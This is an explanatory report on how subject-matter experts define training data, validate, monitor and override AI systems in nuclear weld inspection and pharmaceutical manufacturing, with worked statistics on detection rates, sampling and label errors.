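# The changing role of subject-matter experts when AI systems support specialist work

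## What specialists do around an AI system

An organisation that introduces an artificial intelligence (AI) system into specialist work, such as reading medical scans or sorting radioactive waste, still needs people who know that work. They are usually called subject-matter experts, meaning people with deep knowledge of the work the AI system assists, as distinct from experts in AI. Examples include radiologists, weather forecasters and weld inspectors. Their work changes once software performs part of the task they trained for, and regulators have begun to describe their new role.

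In *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees safety and security at nuclear sites, expects AI to support specialists rather than replace them. The report names five tasks that stay with specialists. They help define the set of examples from which the system learns, validate the system, monitor it in operation, and review its outputs, overriding them where necessary. They also help demonstrate that the system meets safety and environmental requirements, a task for what the industry calls suitably qualified and experienced persons, people whose training and experience fit them for a given safety task.

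The list came out of workshops in which regulators and companies worked through proposed uses of AI. According to ONR (2026), more than 20 people from ten organisations took part over seven months, and the findings are not a formal regulatory position. The workshops covered only models that are trained once, on labelled images or video, to do a single task. The list is therefore informed professional judgement about what experts should do, not a measurement of how well they do it.

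One of the proposals, for handling radioactive sludge, illustrates each job. Workers put the sludge into storage containers called skips, and how full a skip should be depends partly on how runny the sludge is. Under the proposal, a camera would film falling drops of sludge and an AI model would trace how each drop deforms. The software would use this to estimate the sludge's strength and advise the operator how far to fill the skip.

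- **Defining the training set.** The developers will probably build it on a test rig, by dropping materials whose properties they already know. Someone who knows sludge has to decide which materials are a fair stand-in for the real waste.
- **Validating the system.** Validation means showing that a system is fit for its intended use, the written description of the task, inputs and conditions for which an organisation approves it. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" for something else, a sample that tracks progress during training.) The preliminary target here is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly, and a waste specialist has to judge whether that is good enough for filling a skip.
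- **Monitoring it in operation.** The specialist would watch whether the estimates still agree with other measurements after, say, a lamp near the camera dims or a different kind of sludge arrives.
- **Reviewing and overriding.** An override is a human decision that replaces the system's output. Qualified staff would make the final decision on filling, so an operator who can see that the sludge is thinner than the estimate suggests can set the estimate aside.
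- **Supporting the demonstration of safety.** A specialist would work out what happens if the estimate is wrong, and which other protections would catch the error.

### From dictating rules to checking answers

Experts contributed differently to earlier AI. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, distinguishes systems that people curate by hand from systems that learn from data. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were curated by hand. A specialist explained how to reach a decision, and programmers wrote the explanation as rules, such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, consider this disease." Other specialists could read and dispute these rules.

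Supervised learning, the method in ONR's workshops, needs experts to label many examples with an answer, such as "defect" or "no defect". An algorithm then works out a relationship between the examples and the labels, so nobody writes rules. Developers cannot state in advance the right output for every possible image, so in NCC Group's analysis the training data serves as the system's specification. An expert who labels carelessly or leaves out a rare kind of defect has therefore made the specification faulty, and nobody will find the fault by reading the code.

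Large language models have added another kind of work because they generate text. A request for medical advice may have many acceptable answers, so a single label is not enough to grade a model's response. Someone has to write the test questions and describe what a good answer contains, or read the answers afterwards. NCC Group doubt that people can do this on a large scale, and warn that fluent but wrong text is hard to spot. Developers can use a second model to grade the answers, but someone then has to compare its grades with specialists' judgement. Once a product is in use, much of the checking falls to its users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that chat providers disclose that their systems make mistakes and recommend that users check important information.

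### Measuring a system

Developers train a model on one set of examples, the training set, and measure its performance on a separate test set. They score its answers against a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the true answer. For a suspicious area on a scan, this might be a biopsy result. Often it is only the agreed opinion of several experts, and experts differ. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that reviewers may apply different ideas of correctness. Technical teams may look at statistics for a whole population, while specialists may care whether an individual result crosses the threshold for action.

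A good test score can also mislead because developers often make the test set by splitting off part of the collection they train on. NCC Group point out that both parts then share the same gaps. The score shows that the model fits the data, but it takes somebody who knows the place where the system will run to judge whether the data resembles conditions there.

Two numbers summarise many test results. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system catches (engineers also call it recall), and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly passes. Many systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the score at which the system raises an alarm. This threshold is called the operating point. Suppose a system examines 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain a real problem. The following made-up figures show what happens when the threshold moves and the model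 stays the same.

| Threshold for an alarm | Sensitivity | Specificity | Problems caught | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 70% | 95 | 5 | 270 |
| Middle | 85% | 90% | 85 | 15 | 90 |
| High | 65% | 98% | 65 | 35 | 18 |

Going from the high threshold to the low one catches 30 more problems but adds 252 false alarms. ONR treats this choice as part of writing the system's requirements, since false alarms create extra work and missed defects create a safety risk. An engineer can calculate these figures for each threshold, but choosing between thresholds requires knowledge of the consequences of a missed problem.

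When real problems are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases contained a problem, the middle threshold would catch 17 of them and raise 98 false alarms, so about six in seven alarms would be false. NCC Group warns that operators may come to ignore such a system, even when an alarm is genuine.

Moving the threshold for flagging a scan improves either sensitivity or specificity but worsens the other, whereas a better reader can improve both. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, pooled 23 studies. Clinicians' sensitivity was 0.66 without AI and 0.79 with it, and their specificity was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with it. At those rates, clinicians reading 1,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer, would miss 21 cancers with AI instead of 34 without it, and raise 117 false alarms instead of 162.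 However, the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the gain is far from certain.

Test results also go out of date. Drift is a change in inputs or surroundings that makes earlier results unreliable, and even a slowly degrading sensor can cause it. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, the report of an earlier round of workshops in 2023, gives ageing motors and altered lighting as examples. It adds that people can also cause drift, because an organisation may change which defects it will tolerate over the years.

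The people who check the system are also a source of error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. According to NCC Group, users may rely too much on a system because they built up trust on easy cases and carry it over to hard ones, because they keep trusting it after its performance has drifted, or because they lack confidence in their own ability to do a complex task. Conversely, users who see a system fail early on at something they consider simple may disregard it from then on.

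A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The mock cases in ONR's 2026 workshops rested on the claims that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. The experts' other work supplies much of the evidence. Their knowledge of the task informs the requirements and the training data, validation supports the claim that the system meets the requirements at the start, and monitoring supports the claim that it will continue to do so.

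### How much authority the system has

The importance of the expert's review depends on what the AI system is allowed to do by itself. ONR and the Environment Agency distinguish three degrees of authority: the AI gives advice as one input to a decision, makes decisions that a person checks, or acts without any check. In their example, a panel of people normally considers inspection reports on structures in a nuclear plant and decides what to do. An AI system could give the panel its own analysis, bypass the panel and make individual decisions that people can review, or monitor the plant continuously and make decisions that nobody reviews.

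When an AI system only gives advice, experts weigh it against other evidence and have a chance to catch mistakes. Checking a finished decision is harder, because the reviewer has already seen the system's answer and automation bias makes them more likely to accept it. If nobody checks the system's decisions, no expert can stop an individual error, so safety depends on the work done before deployment, on monitoring, and on physical or software limits to what the system can do. NCC Group therefore expects full autonomy to remain confined to uses where every possible action is demonstrably safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

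Arrangements can fall between these degrees. Under the weld inspection proposal in ONR's 2026 report, for instance, a radiographer would check only a sample of the films the AI had cleared, leaving most of them unchecked.

### Whether the expert's work makes the system safer

Legislators have tended to assume that human oversight helps. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. A person can take over when the system fails, or detect a wrong output and decide whether to override it. The third way is synergy, where person and system together do better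 than either would alone.

On the available evidence, a person and an AI working together do not usually outperform the better of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53, across 1,955 measured effects). For the 171 effects where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Results varied widely between studies, so neither average reliably predicts what will happen in a particular workplace.

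How well people and AI systems perform together depends partly on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People can hold back a stronger system by discounting it when it is right, as radiologists did in one study the paper cites. If that pattern holds, an expert's power to override the AI will become less valuable as systems improve, and may eventually do harm.

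But that conclusion applies only to reviewing and overriding, one of the five jobs. Experiments that score people on individual decisions reveal little about who chose the training examples or noticed that the system had drifted. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. A radiologist who adds nothing by second-guessing the system on single scans might still be the first to notice that a new scanner has changed the images. Average accuracy is also an imperfect guide to safety, because a rare error can matter far more than many common ones.

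Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to do something about it; otherwise, the overseer is responsible for harm they cannot prevent. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, since workload, missing information and badly placed approval steps can all weaken it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) notes that a diagnostic model can score well on its own without improving the reasoning of the doctors who consult it. Finding out whether, and under what conditions, experts in these five jobs make a system safer requires studying the work in each job.

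## Nuclear weld inspection: from reading every radiograph to reading a sample

Welds join the pipes and vessels of a nuclear plant, and a flawed weld can leak radioactive material. Inspectors use non-destructive testing to look for flaws without cutting the weld open. In radiography, one of the main methods, X-rays or gamma rays pass through the weld and leave an image on film or a digital detector. A radiographer reads the image for defects such as pores (gas bubbles), wormholes (longer gas cavities) and lack of fusion, where the metal has not joined.

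In ONR's 2025–26 workshops, two companies explored handing most of this reading to AI: Rolls-Royce Submarines, which supplies reactors for the Royal Navy, and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station. In their proposal, a detection model sorts radiographs into those it clears and those with defects. A grading model then sorts the defects into acceptable ones, which can stay in the weld, and actionable ones, which cannot. ONR roughly estimates the benefit at £20 million for a typical new-build project.

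ONR describes the radiographer's remaining work in two ways. In its statement of the problem, a qualified radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and checks the cleared films only periodically. In its summary of the application, the radiographer would "only sample review the AI decisions", which could mean reading only some of the actionable films too. Some false alarms would then go uncorrected and lead to needless repairs. Under either description, no one reviews most of the cleared films.

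### What the 90% target means

The companies aim for a 90% probability of detection for actionable defects at a 95% confidence level, which ONR calls the current industry standard. Inspection engineers call sensitivity "probability of detection". The confidence level is needed because a test with a limited number of defects can only estimate the true detection rate. At 95% confidence, the test has to be hard enough that a system with a true rate of 90% or lower would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

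Finding 29 defects out of 29 is just enough. A system with a true detection rate of 90% would find all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. With 28 defects, the probability would be 0.052, slightly too high. Allowing misses makes it easier for a mediocre system to pass by luck, so the testers need 46 defects if they allow one miss and 61 if they allow two.

They also have to fix the number of defects in advance. If they start with 29 and add 17 more after a single miss, for a total of 46, a system with a true detection rate of 90% gets two chances to pass. Its overall probability of passing then rises to about 7%.

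The test is demanding even for systems that are better than the target:

| True detection rate | Chance of finding 29 out of 29 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 75% |

A developer therefore needs a system that finds well above 90% of actionable defects, or a larger test, to have a good chance of passing. Even a system that meets the 90% target can still miss one in ten of these defects.

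In the weld proposal, the target also has to hold for both models combined. An actionable defect reaches the radiographer only if the detection model finds it and the grading model then rates it as actionable. If each model succeeds 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the pair succeeds about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so testing the detection model alone would overstate the system's performance.

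### Easy and difficult defects

The calculation above treats every defect as equally hard to find. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) measured how much the difficulty varies between defects for human inspectors. They simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks, and five inspectors examined the images twice, about a week apart.

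On average, a crack had to be about 33 microns deep (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) for an inspector to have an even chance of seeing it. This depth varied much more between cracks (standard deviation 14.9 microns) than between inspectors (4.1 microns), though the figure for inspectors is uncertain because there were only five, two of them inexperienced. It varied between cracks because inspectors could see a shallow crack where the weld was thin but not where it was thick. Narrow cracks were also harder to see everywhere, and the uneven surface of the weld camouflaged the smallest ones.

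With these estimates, the researchers' statistical model gives a detection rate of about 66% for cracks 40 microns deep, 90% at about 53 microns, and more than 99% at 80 microns. An inspector would almost certainly pass a test of 29 cracks 80 microns deep, and almost certainly fail one of 29 cracks 40 microns deep. Engineers therefore plot probability of detection against flaw size. They call the size at which the probability is 90% *a*90, and the upper 95% confidence limit on that size *a*90/95.

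ONR's summary of the weld proposal gives no defect size for the 90% target and no separate targets for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion. A test that mixes defect types could easily miss a weakness in detecting one type. If 27 of the 29 defects were pores and two were lack of fusion, a system that detects only half of lack-of-fusion defects would still have a one-in-four chance of finding both. Someone who knows how welds fail has to decide which types and sizes the test must cover.

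### Sampling the cleared films

Suppose the AI system has a true detection rate of 90%, and a batch of films includes 100 actionable defects, each on a different film. The system finds 90 and misses ten, which are among the 10,000 films it clears. A radiographer then reads a random 5% of the cleared films, or 500.

Each missed defect has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the sample has only about a 40% chance of containing at least one. The radiographer also has to notice it. If radiographers detect 90% of the defects they look at, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 37%.

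Reading a sample therefore does very little to catch individual defects. The sample contains an average of 0.5 missed defects, so reading it raises the share of defects found from 90% to 90.5% at best. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten missed defects, the radiographer would have to read about 2,600 films, and most of the ten would probably still go unfound. Even if a sample of 500 contains no missed defects, the full 10,000 films could still contain nearly 60 (at 95% confidence).

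Sampling is much better at revealing a general breakdown. If a change in the X-ray equipment caused the system to miss 100 defects instead of ten, a 5% sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The inspection plan would need to specify the response to a missed defect. One in 500 films suggests about 20 in the whole batch, so it might be sensible to read every film cleared since the equipment last passed a check.

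Radiographers could improve their chances of finding defects the AI missed by choosing films on which they expect it to make errors, such as those of thick welds or joints made by a new method. They would still need a random sample to estimate the miss rate for the whole batch, because hand-picked films cannot provide it.

ONR recommends stricter controls at the start, when nobody knows how reliable an AI system will be, and allows operators to relax them as evidence accumulates. For welds, this could mean reading all the cleared films for a time. ONR also notes that the AI would be one of several independent protections, all of which would have to fail before a missed defect caused harm.

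### Where the defects come from

A developer needs many images of defects to train the models and more to test them, but nuclear manufacturers work to high standards and produce few defective welds. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic data. Someone must then judge whether the substitutes resemble the defects that will occur in real welds.

Workshops can make substitute flaws by cutting slots into metal with a saw or an electric spark, or by repeatedly heating and cooling the metal until it cracks. Software can insert a recorded flaw into data from a part without flaws, or simulate the whole image, as Xia and colleagues did. They point out that making more than 100 physical cracks at random positions in a weld would have been enormously expensive.

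Simulation also raises questions for the expert. The software that Xia and colleagues used agreed with real measurements to within about 2% in one check on aluminium. That is not enough to justify simulated images of a thick steel weld, where about half of the X-rays reaching the detector may have scattered on the way, making small flaws harder to see. The researchers also gave their simulated cracks simple shapes, like those of manufactured test flaws, and acknowledge that cracks caused by ageing are more irregular.

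A poor choice of substitute training data can make a model useless. Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, describe experiments for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with ultrasonic inspection, which uses sound waves instead of X-rays. They trained a model on a flat steel plate with four saw cuts and tested it on a section of pipe with cracks. It missed the crack in all 128 images that contained one. Its overall accuracy was still 73% because it passed all 352 images without a crack.

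The saw cuts may not have been the only problem, since the pipe also had a different shape from the plate. A model trained on the same plate found 262 of 270 flaw images from another section of pipe, which contained both saw cuts and cracks. An engineer could not have predicted the failure on one pipe from the success on the other.

Developers often enlarge a small collection of images by shifting them, adding noise or changing the contrast. This can help a model learn, but 29 altered versions of three real defects should not count as 29 defects in a test. Similarly, Xia and colleagues point out that four inspectors examining the same 100 flaws provide less information than one inspector examining 400 different flaws. Treating such repeats as independent makes test results look more certain than they are.

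### A test without sound welds

According to ONR, the companies train and test their models on images of each type of defect, but not on any "normal" images. Without images of sound welds, the test can measure sensitivity but not specificity, so a system that flagged every film would get a perfect score.

But most films in real use will show sound welds. Out of 10,000 such films, a system with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 100, and one with 80% specificity would wrongly flag 2,000. If a radiographer reviews every actionable film, they would have to read all of these unless the grading model dismissed them first. The time the proposal saves therefore depends heavily on the system's specificity, which the test cannot measure.

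Testers can't get the false-alarm rate for sound welds from images of defective welds alone. Those images show some sound metal around each defect, which a model may learn from and where testers could count false alarms. But films of entirely sound welds may have harmless features that the defect images lack, such as a scratch on the film or an unusual change in thickness. If the test set includes acceptable defects, testers can also measure how often the grading model wrongly calls them actionable, but this doesn't give the false-alarm rate for sound welds either.

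Elen and colleagues' experiments show how detection figures can mislead without this information. One of their models, which looks for anything unusual, caught 268 of 269 flaw images from a pipe but also flagged 183 of 327 images with no flaw. It would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on images with flaws.

### How ENIQ qualifies an inspection

The nuclear industry had procedures for judging inspections long before it considered AI. In Europe, many of these procedures follow guidance from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ). ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) covers the equipment, the written procedure and the personnel. ENIQ wrote it for plants already in service but considers its principles equally suitable for manufacturing, where radiographers inspect new welds.

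The plant operator first specifies the component, the defects that inspectors must find and the performance required. The list of defects comes from industry codes or from specialists in metals and fracture, who should preferably discuss it with inspection specialists. ENIQ holds that qualification is impossible if nobody can specify the types and positions of the defects. An independent panel of experts, the qualification body, then assesses two kinds of evidence.

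**Technical justification** is a written argument for why the inspection should work, drawing on physics, computer models, laboratory studies and past experience. ENIQ wants it because proof by statistics alone often requires too many defects. For example, three types of defect, three sizes and three positions make 27 combinations, and 29 defects for each would come to 783.

**Practical trials** use test pieces with known flaws. In an open trial, the inspectors know about the flaws and have to explain their results to the panel. In a blind trial, they do not know where the flaws are. The panel judges whether the flaws are realistic, or at least harder to find than real ones. ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) calls for defects that are as realistic as possible for the most safety-critical inspections, while simple notches in flat plates may be enough for less critical ones.

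Inspectors usually need a certificate from a national scheme, such as one based on EN ISO 9712. For a particularly demanding inspection, they may also have to take further examinations or a blind trial. ENIQ recommends that inspectors' certificates for a specific inspection expire after an agreed period, but inspectors can renew them by showing that they have kept doing the work satisfactorily. A certificate for equipment or a procedure can remain valid until something changes.

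ENIQ also tries to limit how much depends on an individual's experience. It considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification unless it sets out each step of a decision. Even instructions that seem minor can matter. When Xia and colleagues first let inspectors choose how the computer converted X-ray data into shades of grey, the inspectors missed far more flaws, and the researchers had to prescribe the settings and repeat the test.

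### What changes with machine learning

A trained model does not fit easily into this system, because nobody can write out its decision steps as they would for a human analyst. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also known as Recommended Practice 13, relies more on experiments and less on physical reasoning. The developer must freeze the model before qualification, so that the version in use is the one that passed. What else needs qualifying depends on the model's role:

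| Role of the model | What the human analyst reads | What needs qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check on a human analysis | Everything | The model, since its results may influence the analyst |
| Alerts during a human analysis | Everything | The model, since its alerts influence the analyst |
| First screener | Areas that the model flags | Detection and positioning, plus any sizing or classification it performs |
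| Sole analyst | Nothing | Every part of the analysis |

The weld proposal resembles the first-screener arrangement, but its grading model can also classify a defect as acceptable without a person looking at it. That classification would need qualifying too.

When a model screens the data first, ENIQ regards the model as taking over responsibility for the areas it does not flag. Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, says responsibility for inspection results stays with qualified people and organisations. ONR says legal accountability stays with the company that holds the duty under nuclear law. A radiographer can hardly answer for a defect on a film they were not asked to read. It seems fairer to hold responsible the people who qualified the system and decided how many films to sample.

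Recommended Practice 13 also changes the evidence needed for qualification. The training data must include representative examples with and without flaws. The weld proposal does not appear to meet this condition. Developers must keep a separate set of data for the final qualification. For conventional inspections, ENIQ prefers to test the procedure in an open trial and the personnel in a blind one. For machine learning, it recommends a single blind trial of the procedure, because the operator has less influence on the result. The trial should include defects that are hard to detect for physical reasons. It may also need types that were rare in the training data, which the model might miss even if a radiographer would find them obvious.

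ENIQ suggests monitoring the false-alarm rate after the system enters service. Sound areas far outnumber flaws, so if the model makes more errors on unfamiliar data, people will probably notice extra false alarms before a missed defect. This would suit the weld proposal, since radiographers would be reading flagged films anyway. But they would need to know the normal rate to recognise an increase, and a test without sound welds cannot provide it.

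The warning will not always come. The model that missed every crack in Elen and colleagues' pipe also produced no false alarms, so a radiographer watching only the flagged images would have had nothing to look at. Reading a sample of the cleared images could have exposed the failure. The two forms of monitoring therefore complement each other.

### AI at operating reactors

In 2025 the Swedish utility Vattenfall used AI as a first screener in an ultrasonic inspection at its Ringhals nuclear plant. Inspectors were checking for cracks where tubes pass through the reactor vessel head, the thick steel lid of the reactor. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) calls this the first AI application in a nuclear power plant to require regulatory approval. The journal belongs to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an energy research organisation that helped develop the system.

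The task is tedious. A reactor head has 60 to 80 of these openings, and analysts review the equivalent of four miles of data, where signs of a problem may occupy a quarter of an inch. They work in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut down. PNNL, a US national laboratory, reports that examiners at two American plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, overlooked flaws in the recorded data. Investigators cited long working hours among the causes, and PNNL's suggestions include having a second person read the data independently.

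According to Vattenfall's *PBM2 edition 6E*, Swedish rules require operators to inspect reactor vessels with qualified systems. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) reports that the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification. Ringhals had no suitable test pieces, so EPRI sent some from the United States, and the Swedish experts had to decide whether to accept them.

The AI then had to find every flaw in a blind test before any analyst could look at the data. After it did, the analysts took their part of the test with access to both the full data and the flagged areas, and all of them passed.

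At the first of two consecutive shutdowns, the analysts did not trust the AI and rechecked all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident it was not missing anything, and at the second shutdown they relied on it from the start. In earlier field trials, the AI had flagged about 3% of the data. EPRI (2025) reports that AI-assisted analysis takes about two minutes per opening, compared with 90 minutes of focused human reading.

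These figures are good evidence that the system saves time, but weaker evidence about safety. EPRI Journal does not report how many of the same analysts would have passed the blind test without AI, so the perfect pass rate cannot show that AI improved their performance. The analysts' growing confidence is also hard to interpret because cracks are rare. If the reactor heads contained few or none, the AI had little chance to miss one during the several days of checking. The blind test included known flaws to detect, so it is more informative than the rechecking about whether the AI misses cracks.

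Results from one component may not carry over to another. Elen and colleagues tested a commercial system on welds between different metals. The system came from Trueflaw, the Finnish company that developed the Ringhals system with EPRI. An experienced inspector compared each of its findings with the known flaws. The system found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three. The 95% interval runs from about 81% to 99%, so the result falls short of the standard of 90% detection at 95% confidence. More than half of the findings they counted were false alarms. A newer version in June 2025 found all the flaws but raised even more false alarms.

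Elen and colleagues measured the software on its own, and EPRI Journal describes analysts working with it. Neither compares the same inspectors on the same data with and without AI. A trial that did would need realistic hidden flaws, plenty of sound material, and enough time for fatigue to set in, since that is one of the main problems the AI is supposed to relieve.

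## Drug manufacturing: a draft rule that names the expert's duties

Companies that make medicines for the European Union must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules meant to keep every batch up to standard. In July 2025 regulators proposed an addition on AI, draft Annex 22. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it together with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. Unlike ONR's informal list of tasks for specialists, the draft would make a specialist responsible for particular documents.

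The text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, runs to six pages and covers critical uses of AI, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Three clauses give work to a "process subject matter expert", someone who knows the manufacturing process:

| Clause | Document | The expert's part |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Description of the intended use | Responsible for its adequacy |
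| 4.2 | Acceptance criteria (the pass marks) | Responsible for defining them |
| 7.2 | Test plan | Involved in developing it |

The company has to approve all three documents before testing starts, though the draft does not specify who approves them.

Using a camera to inspect vials, the small glass bottles that hold injectable drugs, is an example of this work. Some countries require manufacturers to inspect every filled container. According to IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the drug industry's international federation, manual inspection can delay production, and older image-processing software often rejects many good vials. Suppose a company wants a trained model to accept or reject each vial instead. The company and its figures below are made up.

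### Describing the task

Clause 3.1 asks for a detailed description of the task and of the data the model will receive, including "all common and rare variations". The expert might write:

> The camera accepts or rejects clear 10 ml vials of one colourless solution on filling line 2. Faults are cracks, particles and badly seated stoppers. Air bubbles, droplets on the outside and small differences between our two suppliers' glass are harmless. The camera is not for brown glass or cloudy liquids.

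A data scientist could find the bubbles by looking through the images. But if the factory uses its second glass supplier for only a few weeks a year, the images may not include that glass, and only someone who knows the factory would notice the gap. Under clause 3.2, the company should then divide the inputs into relevant subgroups, such as types of defect or production sites.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that used an AI tool outside the conditions it was trained for. The tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from the approved way of working. It had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated the risk as low or medium, although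 some of the deviations should have been rated high. Quality staff approved every rating because each looked reasonable. They found the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

If the description had named the site, it would have shown that packaging was outside the intended use. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

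### Setting the pass mark

Clause 4.2 makes the expert responsible for the acceptance criteria, and clause 4.3 requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. For the camera, that process is human inspection.

As with welds, an overall pass mark could hide a weakness in finding one type of fault. Suppose the company tests its inspectors and the camera on the same 300 faulty vials:

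| Fault | Vials | Inspectors find | Camera finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly seated stopper | 200 | 180 (90%) | 198 (99%) |
| Particle in the liquid | 100 | 80 (80%) | 65 (65%) |
| All faults | 300 | 260 (87%) | 263 (88%) |

The camera does slightly better overall but lets through 35 vials with particles instead of 20. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups, so the expert could require the camera to catch at least 90% of vials with stopper defects and 80% of those with particles. The expert would also need to limit how many good vials the camera may reject.

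The company can measure its inspectors' detection rate by hiding vials with known faults among good ones and counting how many they find. However, Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, believes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. A small trial would give only a rough estimate. If inspectors found 16 of 20 vials with particles, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94% (at 95% confidence).

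Testing the camera also takes more faulty vials when the inspectors it is compared with are better. To show with 95% confidence that the camera finds more than 80% of a type of fault, testers need 14 faulty vials with no misses, but to show that it finds more than 99%, they need 299 with no misses. Faulty vials may be as hard to collect as defective welds, and clause 5.6 advises against using generative AI to produce test data.

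IFPMA suggests that regulators may hold digital systems to a higher standard than people, and argues that measuring human performance would allow the same standard for both. But matching human performance is not always good enough. If inspectors miss one in five particles, a camera that also misses one in five meets the minimum in clause 4.3. The expert can set a higher pass mark, and should if the technology can reach it.

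The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, objected to parts of both clauses. ISPE (2025) pointed out that AI may change a process so much that nobody can compare the old and new versions directly. It also proposed deleting the sentence that makes the expert responsible for the criteria, because it thinks the annex should state what companies must achieve and let them decide how. Deleting the sentence would give companies more freedom, but it would also let them leave the criteria to the people who built the model.

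### Checking the labels

The test is reliable only if its labels are correct. Clause 5.3 calls for "a very high degree of correctness" and suggests that companies verify the labels using several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests.

Suppose three experts examine each vial separately, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time.

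Experts who learned from the same teacher or work under the same lamp may make the same errors. Suppose every expert misjudges the same 5% of vials, perhaps because a particle sits behind the metal cap, and each expert is still right 90% of the time overall. The majority is then right only 94.2% of the time, and adding experts cannot raise this above 95%. A laboratory could do better by opening the vial and filtering its contents.

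If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect camera agrees with only 95% of them. A camera that had learned the experts' mistakes could even get a higher score. Wrong labels do more damage to measured sensitivity when faults are uncommon. Suppose a test set has 1,000 vials, and 5% of the labels are wrong in each row:

| True condition | Labelled faulty | Labelled good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty vials | 95 | 5 |
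| 900 good vials | 45 | 855 |

A perfect camera rejects only the 100 vials that really are faulty. It rejects 95 of the 140 vials labelled "faulty", so its measured sensitivity is 68%, and it would fail a pass mark of 80% despite making no mistakes. Even if 97.2% of the labels were correct, its measured sensitivity would be only 79%.

Most of this error comes from the 45 good vials that experts labelled faulty. The company could correct those labels by rechecking only the 140 vials labelled faulty, rather than all 1,000.

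### Keeping the test separate

Developers can spoil a test by training the model on examples from it. Under Section 6 of the draft, companies should therefore collect the test data after training or set it aside before training. They should restrict access to it and record when and how often they use it. The rule also covers physical objects, so a vial photographed for training should generally not be used in the test, even in a new photograph, because the model may recognise a scratch on the glass.

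The record of use matters because retesting makes a lucky pass more likely, as in weld inspection. If ten versions of the camera each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

Clause 6.5 applies the same idea to people. Staff who have had access to the test data should not help train the model. Someone who knows the test contains many hairline cracks might ask for more of them in the training set, perhaps without meaning to cheat. The score would rise, but the camera might be no better at finding other faults.

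This is awkward for a factory with only one expert on faulty vials. If that person labels the test set, they cannot also label the training set alone. Where a company cannot keep the two groups apart, the draft lets someone who has seen the test data work on training only alongside a colleague who has not. ISPE accepts the principle of independence but considers the detailed rules very difficult to apply, and wants to delete everything after the first sentence of the section. Working in pairs already addresses part of that objection, although a small company may struggle to spare a second person.

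### Planning the test

Clause 7.2 requires a plan that sets out the pass marks, each step of the test and how to calculate the results. The expert must be involved, and the calculation can depend on their knowledge of the factory.

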